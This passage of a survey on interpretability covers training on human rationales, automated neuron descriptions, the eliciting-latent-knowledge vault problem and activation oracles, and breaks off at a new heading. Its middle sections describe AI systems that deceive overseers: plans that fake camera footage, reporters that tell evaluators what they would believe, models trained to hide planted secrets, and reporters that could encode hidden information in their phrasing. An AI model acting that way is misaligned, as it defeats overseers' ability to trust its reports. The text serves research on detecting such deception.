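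Results for current models are mixed but better than earlier results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every tested model's explanations helped observers, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, note that such explanations are often unfaithful. They trained models on explanations built from feature attributions instead of human text, and the improvement in faithfulness carried over between three styles of explanation.

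### Training on the marked words

The words that workers marked in e-SNLI can guide a model more directly, much as marked pixels do in the gradient penalty for images. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT, an earlier pretrained language model, to direct its attention to those words. Attention weights set how much the model draws on each word when it builds its summary of the sentence pair. The loss is

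label error + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where aₕᵢ is the weight that attention head h (one of several sets of weights in a layer) gives word i. The target dᵢ divides the attention equally among the relevant words. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the worker wrote that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. The relevant words are "dog" in both sentences, "swims" and "sleeping", so each has a target of 0.25. Guiding three of the heads worked better than guiding all of them.

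The table gives average accuracy over 25 training runs.

| Test set | BERT | With human marks |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| HANS, where simple rules about sentence structure fail | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| ANLI, deliberately difficult examples | 31.8% | 31.4% |

The gains are small, but they came from the content of the marks. When the team shuffled the target weights within each sentence, accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.5%, lower than with ordinary training. A plausible mechanism is that guiding attention makes the model depend less on hints in the hypothesis. Ordinary BERT gave the premise only 23% of this attention, and guiding all the heads raised that to 51%. Stronger models have less to gain. For DeBERTa, a later model, accuracy on SNLI rose only from 92.59% to 92.69%.

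Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested whether training a model on sentences that people have marked as reasons also improves the explanations it gives. They trained two networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Both gave each sentence in a review a weight, but only one learned its weights from human marks. Crowd workers saw each network's three highest-weighted sentences and chose the set that better supported the classification. They preferred the network trained on human marks for 43% of reviews and the other for 20%, and rated the two equal for the rest. The network trained on human marks tended to select opinions, such as praise for the acting, while the other often selected plot summary.

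It was also more accurate, 90.0% against 88.5%, though that is a difference of three reviews out of 200. The judges saw only reviews that both networks had classified correctly, and they judged plausibility. On reviews that both got wrong, the network trained on human marks tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong answer, while the other highlighted more that supported the right one, but Strout and colleagues had too few cases to be sure. Highlights that support a wrong answer may explain the error more faithfully, but they are less likely to alert a user to it.

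### Why a good reason may not be enough

The text people mark as their reasons can omit information that a model would need. For the claim "Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros Pictures", one person did not mark the statement that Legendary has belonged to the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group since 2016. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) measured how often such omissions matter by giving BERT only the marked text.

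On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, BERT's accuracy rose from 68% with the full passage to 74% with only the marked text. But BERT still answered incorrectly with 26% of the human rationales, and in about a quarter of those cases it would have been right with the full passage. Removing about 40% of the marked words eliminated the benefit, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

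On e-SNLI, BERT did worse when given only the marked words, but its accuracy rose to nearly 100% after the researchers trained it on such input. Carton and colleagues attribute this to label leakage. Under the marking rules, workers could not mark any words in the premise of a neutral pair but had to mark at least one there for the other two labels, so the position of the marks identifies every neutral pair.

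The usual training method has one network predict which words people marked and another answer from the predicted text. It treats every marked word as equally valuable, and it lowered accuracy on MultiRC from 68.1% to 67.0%. Carton and colleagues changed it to penalise missed words more heavily, select whole sentences, and tag the selected text as important while leaving the rest visible. The best version reached 71.2%, about 3 points above the 68.1% baseline. The gains were 1.3 points on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and 0.4 on e-SNLI, which was not statistically significant. These results may be slightly inflated because each is the best of dozens of variants tried on that dataset. Ignoring the human rationales that had misled BERT did not help.

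Carton and colleagues acknowledge that the tags weaken the explanation. A network that can read only the selected text must base its answer on that text, but one that sees the whole passage with some sentences tagged can ignore the tags. The versions that gained most from human reasons on MultiRC and FEVER therefore came with the weakest guarantee that they had used those reasons.

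## Descriptions of neurons learned from people

The written reasons in the last section each explained one answer, but people can also describe part of a network, such as a single neuron. A neuron is one of the numbers in an activation. To describe one, people usually run many inputs through the network, find the ones that make the neuron's value largest, and write down what those inputs share. If the top pictures all show animals' legs, the description is "the legs of animals". This is a guess about which concept the neuron stands for, and a few top inputs can easily suggest the wrong one.

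### A describer trained on human sentences

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used descriptions written by people to build MILAN, a system that describes neurons in vision networks. For each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, they collected the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it was most active. Three crowd workers per neuron then each wrote a sentence about what the highlighted regions had in common.

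A captioning model trained on these sentences estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the highlighted regions E would write the description d. Choosing the most probable description favours stock phrases, because a word like "animals" is a fairly likely answer for many sets of pictures. A second model, trained on the sentences without the pictures, therefore estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any neuron. MILAN chooses the description with the highest

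log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

With λ = 1, this is the logarithm of p(d | E) / p(d), the likelihood of the description divided by its general frequency. One neuron in the study responded to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The table gives invented probabilities for two descriptions of this neuron. The last column is p(d | E) / p(d)^0.2, which ranks descriptions in the same order as the formula with λ = 0.2.

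| Description | Probability given the pictures | Probability for any neuron | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.087 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.091 |

Choosing the description most likely given the pictures would produce "animals". Dividing that likelihood by the description's full frequency favours the specific description by a factor of 20. Full division also penalises ordinary words like "the" and produces broken sentences, so Hernandez and colleagues used λ = 0.2. With that value, a phrase 32 times as common as its rival is still chosen if it is more than twice as likely given the pictures, so the protection against stock phrases is fairly weak. MILAN described one neuron that responded to sea life as "similar color patterns".

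To see whether MILAN could describe unfamiliar networks, the team trained it on all but one network and compared its descriptions of the remaining network's neurons with people's. They measured similarity in meaning with BERTScore, which is 1 for identical texts. The table also shows how well the human descriptions agreed with one another.

| Network and its training pictures | One label from a fixed list | Captioning alone | MILAN | Agreement between people |
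|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, objects | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, scenes | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, but this doesn't make it better than a person at describing neurons. Across the tests, its descriptions were shorter than people's (2.7 words against 4.5) and used fewer different words (about 1,000 against 4,600), so it probably wrote something close to the typical answer. The two kinds of agreement may also not be strictly comparable. More importantly, the score only measures whether MILAN writes what people would write about 15 pictures, so a model that imitates captions well would score well even if the neuron behaved quite differently on other pictures. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity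 check and argue that the real test is whether the descriptions are useful.

Their best evidence that the descriptions are useful comes from an experiment with a planted shortcut, much like the source tag on the horse photographs. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the pictures. It scored 69.9% on ordinary test pictures but 58.8% on test pictures with a random class name in the corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The team deleted these neurons one at a time, starting with those that mattered least to accuracy on held-out training pictures. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points. Deleting neurons chosen without the descriptions, in the same kind of order, raised it by less than 1 point.

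The descriptions therefore identified neurons that carried the shortcut, although deleting them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The 4.9-point gain is also slightly inflated, because the team used misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting. Without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

### Explain, simulate, score

For language models, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write the descriptions. They covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the three steps:

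1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text with the neuron's activation next to each token, and writes a short explanation. The team found that this worked best with the excerpts that activated the neuron most.
2. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads only the explanation and some text, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

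Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "She left on Wednesday evening" are 0, 0, 0, 9 and 3. From the explanation "days of the week", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.94 with the actual activations. From "verbs and days of the week", it might predict 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0, which lowers the correlation to 0.49. The score is a form of simulatability in which the observer predicts a neuron's activations instead of a model's answer.

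A high correlation does not show that the explanation captures what the neuron does for the rest of the network. The team therefore also used an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token change:

1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

This score is 1 if the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 if they work no better than a constant. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

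OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In the network's tenth layer, the average was 0.147. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a short sentence cannot cover them all. The team also searched for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, adjusting each combination to fit its explanation. The combinations in the same layer averaged 0.718, but the search had optimised them for this score.

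Contractors also wrote explanations for comparison, and theirs scored higher than GPT-4's. By the following year, machine-written descriptions were scoring higher than human ones on a similar measure. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons of this kind in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their system wrote 25 candidates for each neuron and kept the one with the best score. Its descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those the researchers wrote by hand for a subset. The researchers did not get 25 attempts, and the simulator had trained on machine-written descriptions, so it may have been better at using that style.

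Scoring the candidates removes some plausible but wrong descriptions. For one neuron, a candidate about "stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron responded to these letters, and the first description came from words like "stable" that happened to contain them.

### Testing the descriptions on new inputs

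*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests 300 of the GPT-2 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. It first shows how an explanation can score this well and still be wrong. The score used ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulator makes a mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five random ones does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years.

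According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most human checks also test only whether an explanation matches the inputs that activate the neuron most.

Huang and colleagues instead looked for errors in both directions. They had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether they fitted the explanation.

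precision = share of the fitting phrases that activated the neuron = 0.64

recall = share of the activating phrases that fitted the explanation = 0.50

A neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, a higher original score did not mean fewer errors. The test counts any activation above zero, however faint, and the explanations might look better if it counted only strong ones. Even so, the explanations scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons.

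Some errors come from ambiguous wording. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". In the similar phrase "mentions of pizza and related food items", the related items could be Italian food or the ingredients of pizza. For "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", a reader can't tell whether a question mark counts. Two people could agree that such an explanation describes a neuron well and still expect different behaviour from the neuron.

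The second test was an intervention. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the value it has for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such tests on numbers, verb tenses and the capitals of countries, replacing the values of groups of neurons whose explanations best matched the concept. Except on numbers, this changed the answers about as often as replacing the values of randomly chosen neurons did.

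The researchers never found a single neuron that could change the answer by itself, so part of the failure lies in treating neurons as the unit to explain. But the explanations also missed neurons that mattered. When the researchers chose neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words, the replacements had a much larger effect. In the first layer, a fifth of the neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect of the whole layer.

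### A model that describes its own features

Neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so much recent work describes features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and each direction is a feature. There are too many features for people to describe by hand. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that using an open model to describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, and reported that the explanations are similar to human ones.

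Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to produce these descriptions directly from a feature, without any example inputs. They inserted the feature's direction into the model as if it were a word, asked what it meant, and trained the model to answer with the feature's label from Neuronpedia, a public collection. Language models wrote these labels after looking at the inputs that activated each feature, so human concepts entered only through the language those models had learned.

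The features came from Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained that model to describe its own features, trained other models to describe the same ones, and tested all the models on 1,550 new features. One column of the table gives a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how well each description matched the label. The other two give the correlation score multiplied by 100, one for features and one for whole activations. None of the models had trained on whole activations.

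| Source of the description | Match with label | Correlation, features | Correlation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
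| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| The labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The results of Li and colleagues fit the claim that a model can describe activations that resemble its own, which is more modest than their conclusion that a model has privileged access to its own internals. Llama 3 8B, whose activations are nearly the same as those of Llama 3.1 8B, described that model's features as well as the model itself did. When they repeated the experiment with the features of Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma matched the labels better (57.1) than Gemma itself (43.5) or an unrelated Llama model (34.5). A similar model also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B had reached 71% of its final match with the labels, and Qwen had reached 35%.

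The trained model's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the labels it had learned from. This is possible because many labels were poor, and a model that fits thousands of them can learn the general pattern without copying each mistake. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". Its label mentioned technical terms about computation, while the trained model described phrases that indicate comparison or contrast. A person examined 100 of the model's descriptions that the judge had given the lowest rating, and attributed about 43 of the failures to poor labels and about 27 to the model's own mistakes.

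The team also trained models to predict the result of an intervention. The model is told that someone will replace part of an activation while it processes a sentence, and must say whether the answer will change and to what. Its response is checked against the outcome of an experiment, so a fluent description gets no credit if the prediction is wrong. Qwen3 8B predicted its own outcomes exactly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama trained on the same outcomes and 5.0% for untrained Qwen. But a version of Qwen trained without seeing the inserted activation still scored 59.9%, so most of this ability came from the sentence and the location of the change. The results show useful self-prediction, but they are only weak evidence that the model was reading the activation.

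### Where human and machine labels part

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, tested what changes when software replaces human annotators. Their method finds the combination of concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog", whose regions in a picture overlap most with the regions where a neuron is active. People usually mark where the concepts appear, but La Rosa and Gilpin also used an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which marks the regions that match any word the user supplies.

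They produced human-based and machine-based descriptions of 512 neurons in a scene classifier, using the same list of concepts, and divided each neuron's activations into five ranges. The two sets of descriptions shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts, from the weakest activations to the strongest. Agreement was lowest for the strongest activations, which people usually look at when they describe a neuron. Both sets of descriptions overlapped with the neurons' active regions about equally well, so the overlap doesn't show which are right.

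La Rosa and Gilpin traced the differences to several causes. Sometimes the segmentation model was wrong, as when it labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. More often, the boundaries of a concept differed between the two sources. One neuron was described as "CD player" with human marks and "video player" with machine marks, probably for the same kind of object. In other cases, the list had no word for what the neuron responded to, such as a visual pattern, and each method produced a different substitute.

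Human annotations did worse when they came from pictures unrelated to the network's task. No suitable annotations existed for a network that identifies birds, so the researchers used annotated scenes instead, which produced descriptions such as "pool table" and "car". A hundred people rated how relevant the descriptions were to the network's task, from 1 to 5. Descriptions from the scene annotations averaged 1.51, while those from the open-vocabulary method, which used a list of concepts chosen for birds, averaged 4.30. A third method could name only everyday categories and often produced "bird" or "animal". Its concepts were rated the most likely to appear in the highlighted regions, but such words barely distinguish one neuron from another in that network.

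The open-vocabulary method also lets people add a concept when they notice that one is missing. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no such concept, and both methods had described the neuron with terms like "trade name". After the researchers added the missing concepts, the new description overlapped better with the neuron's active regions. People edit only the list, and the software keeps a new concept only if it fits the activations better than the old ones.

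## The thought experiment of the guarded vault

People can check a description of a neuron by running more pictures through the network. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks what to do when a model knows something that people cannot check. The report, published by an AI safety nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, presents the problem as a story about a vault.

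An AI protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. It uses a prediction model, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The AI searches for action sequences whose predicted footage people would rate as good. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of them would swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. Their footage would look as good as that from a sequence that keeps the diamond safe, so the search may well choose one of them.

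To predict what the camera will show after the theft, the prediction model must represent the tampering in some way. The developers therefore add a second network, the reporter, which takes the prediction model's activations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on people's answers in simple cases, where people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

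### Two reporters with the same score

Let z be the prediction model's activations in one case and r(z) the reporter's answer. Training minimises the average, over the simple cases, of

error(r(z), the person's answer)

At least two kinds of reporter bring this to zero:

direct translator: r(z) = T(z)

human simulator: r(z) = H(v(z))

T converts the model's own representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the model records what is at every point in space, T checks whether the diamond is at any of those points. In the other formula, v(z) is what a person would see, which is the actions and the predicted footage, and H gives the conclusion the person would draw from them. The table gives the answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" in five cases.

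| What happens | What the camera shows | Person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A steel door stops a robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photograph over the lens, crookedly, and takes the diamond | Edges of a photograph | No | No | No |
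| A robber feeds the camera a perfect false picture and takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which is also the only one that people get wrong. Adding more cases that people can label correctly would not separate them. Adding cases like the last one, with people's answers as labels, would favour the human simulator. If people labelled 1,000 cases and a false picture fooled them in five, the direct translator would match 99.5% of the labels and the human simulator would match all of them.

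Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. Suppose an evaluator rewards the answers it believes, makes no mistakes during training, and would make some in other situations. A system that answers honestly and one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe then earn the same reward in training, so a training method with no preference between equally capable systems may produce either. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and a model can learn their pattern, then every system that earns the most reward simulates the evaluator. The title overstates the result, because the theorem doesn't cover methods that do prefer one kind of system, perhaps by inspecting the network's internals.

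The same problem is worse for explanations. A reporter trained on human-written answers to "Why did you choose this plan?" could become a direct translator, which would give a faithful explanation, or a human simulator, which would give only a plausible one. In simple cases people know what happened to the diamond, but even then they rarely know why a network gave its answer. If people had written reasons for the labels on the horse photographs, they would have mentioned the horse, and training would have penalised a reporter for honestly mentioning the source tag.

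### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues judge each remedy by looking for one possible situation in which training would still end up with the human simulator.

Some remedies extend the range of cases that people can label. For example, a person could operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing, but the operator knows the truth and can supply the label. With such labels, a reporter that copies this observer makes mistakes in training, but one that copies an ideally thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, does not. The second reporter would still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

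AI assistants might teach people such facts, but this could be too expensive. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain to people why they fold that way. If the same is true of the vault, the prediction model will contain knowledge that people don't yet have, unless its developers spend much more than competitors who skip the teaching. People could also adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so they could predict the footage perfectly and still not know how to answer the question.

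Other remedies keep the same labels but change what training favours. One is to penalise complexity. This might favour the direct translator, which needs only rules for finding things like diamonds in the activations, over the human simulator, which has to contain a person's whole understanding of the world. But the translator may have to grow with the prediction model, while the size of the human simulator depends only on the person. If the human simulator needs a million parameters and the translator needs one for every 1,000 variables in the prediction model, the penalty favours the human simulator once the prediction model has more than a billion variables.

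A penalty on computation looks more promising. The human simulator has to compute what a person would infer, while the translator can reuse inferences that the prediction model has already made. This advantage disappears if the training cases are easy for a person to work out, because the human simulator then needs only a small, fixed amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether developers could choose training cases hard enough to preserve the advantage.

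They also consider penalising a reporter for reading activations that the prediction model computes late, since it computes the predicted footage last. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the model can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" at this point finishes sooner than the translator, and is wrong if the robber takes the diamond.

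People can also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across cases. Two robberies might be almost identical except that one leaves a visible trace of tampering. A human simulator reports tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious. However, a more elaborate reporter could compute which set of answers would seem consistent to a person and give those. The computation needed depends mostly on how well people can check, so with a large enough prediction model, this may still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument has gaps, and it seems the weakest of their counterexamples.

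In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* list the main types with a counterexample to each. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary even when the footage is the same. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the activations as a random number to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Others wanted to reward answers that help a second network guess the prediction model's activations, much as some later activation translators do without any human answers. A reporter could earn this reward by secretly encoding information about the activations in its phrasing.

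One prize-winning proposal relied on continuity. In a series of robberies, a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change from one robbery to the next, while the human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Penalizing sudden changes would expose the simulator if similar situations always produced similar activations. But a model might store facts in something like sentences, where inserting "not" changes the activations only slightly even though it describes a very different situation.

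### What training finds in practice

These counterexamples only need to be possible. Christiano and colleagues argue that the standard should be this strict because a method suited to today's models may fail soon after models can outsmart people, leaving little time to develop another. They disagree about the odds that any method meets the standard, but Christiano put them at about 50%. Still, the standard treats a method that would fail in one case in a million the same as one that would nearly always fail. Developers choosing a method also need to know which reporter training usually produces.

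Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, give reasons for some optimism. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, and for a model that already has a clear concept of truth, answering truthfully may be simpler than reproducing people's errors. In earlier experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some of its mistakes. Harris and colleagues warn that a model is still likely to learn errors that follow a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user.

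Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models whose answers can differ from what they know. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On addition questions with Bob in the prompt, for example, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

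They then trained probes, linear classifiers that read a model's activations, on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The right answer and the model's answer are the same for Alice but differ for Bob, so a probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to detect either one. The score is the probability that a probe rates a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's hard questions with the correct answers scored 0.87, so the best type closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

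Probes in the middle layers usually detected the right answer, but some in later layers tracked the model's upcoming answer, right or wrong. A developer who picked the wrong layer could get a probe that fails in the same cases as the model's answers. The models had also learned most of the subject matter before light fine-tuning added Bob's mistakes, which probably left their knowledge easy to find. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small add-on, the best figure dropped from 76% to 69%.

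*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) simulates the vault in short Python programs. In each program, a protector and a robber change a list that initially contains a diamond, and the program then prints the results of three checks for signs of the diamond. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock that is just as hard passes one check and altered code fakes the other two. The team trained a model to predict the results of the checks, then tried to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond was really there. They had trustworthy labels only for simple programs without tampering.

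Four techniques beat the simple baselines, although Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the techniques came to a classifier trained on the true answers. No technique made much progress on a more practical task, telling correct functions from wrong ones that pass their tests. The models had trouble with that task even when trained on the true answers, so there may have been little knowledge to extract.

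The vault story assumes that a model's answers conceal what it knows, and Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the cause can be trivial. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It always answered "yes", so its accuracy was 50%. A probe scored 0.96, on the same scale as in the Alice and Bob tests, for logical structures it had not trained on. But the model also gave "yes" a bigger lead over "no" when the conclusion was valid, and that lead alone scored 0.89. Requiring a larger lead for a "yes", with a cut-off chosen on other structures, raised accuracy to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 0.01 higher than the lead. Some apparent cases of hidden knowledge may therefore be badly set thresholds, which developers can fix without reading activations.

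Models can also learn to conceal a fact planted by researchers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a piece of information, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. The techniques that worked best for uncovering the secret involved writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

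The clearest evidence for the pessimists comes from Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested how well methods that use either easy labelled questions or no labels could tell right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Adding punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. When given statements by politicians and others, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning, even when prompted to identify the true ones.

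Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Someone's belief can evidently be more prominent than the truth, so a reporter could end up resembling the human simulator even without the elaborate circumstances in the counterexamples. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might do better.

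One contest proposal was to tag each training answer with the quality of its judge, then ask the model for the answers of a better judge than any in training. The centre objected that a model might behave badly when given a tag it had never seen. Harris and colleagues tried something similar with a 7-billion-parameter model that had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while wrongly accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated.

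When the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, which never happened in training, the model wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6% of tests, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs with descriptions, the model kept the habit of agreeing. In training, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than agreeing with it whenever the evaluator's suggestibility was below 1, so the model did not have to extrapolate far.

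These experiments all used questions whose answers the researchers knew, because they needed the answers to score the results. The experiments provide good evidence about whether a method finds the truth when the model and people share the relevant concepts, but little evidence about the harder counterexamples, in which the prediction model relies on physics that nobody understands or has no concept of a diamond.

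## Translating a model's internal activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so its user has to know in advance what to look for. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and write about them in ordinary sentences. These translators describe the activations that one particular text produced, whereas a description of a neuron has to hold for every input. People write very little of the training material. The translators get human concepts from the language they have already learned, and from summaries and questions written mostly by other models.

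### Answering questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. To use such an oracle, a person runs the original model on some text and saves the activation at one layer for each token. The person then gives the oracle a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

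h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Training needs questions whose answers the researchers already have. The team used about a million examples of three kinds:

- Conversations that began with instructions on how the assistant should behave, such as talking like a pirate. The questions concern the behaviour, for example "What is the assistant's tone?", and the instructions supply the answer.
- Seven existing collections of labelled text, turned into yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive.
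- Ordinary text, where the oracle receives activations from a few tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after them. This kind needs no labels.

The main tests used the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. In one set, each model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Although the oracle was trained only on the original model, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On models that followed a coded instruction while concealing it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Techniques that only prompted the model did better on one of the three types of secret.

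Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often guess when the activations contain little relevant information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to the training questions about assistants' instructions. They think the activations often don't contain the answers, in which case training rewards guessing. They had a language model write new questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, chosen to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. With these questions, the average score on their tests, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.310, and with several other changes it reached 0.435.

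Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree can also filter out guesses. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When a word was accepted only if at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed on it, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but the method gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

### Writing a description and rebuilding the activation

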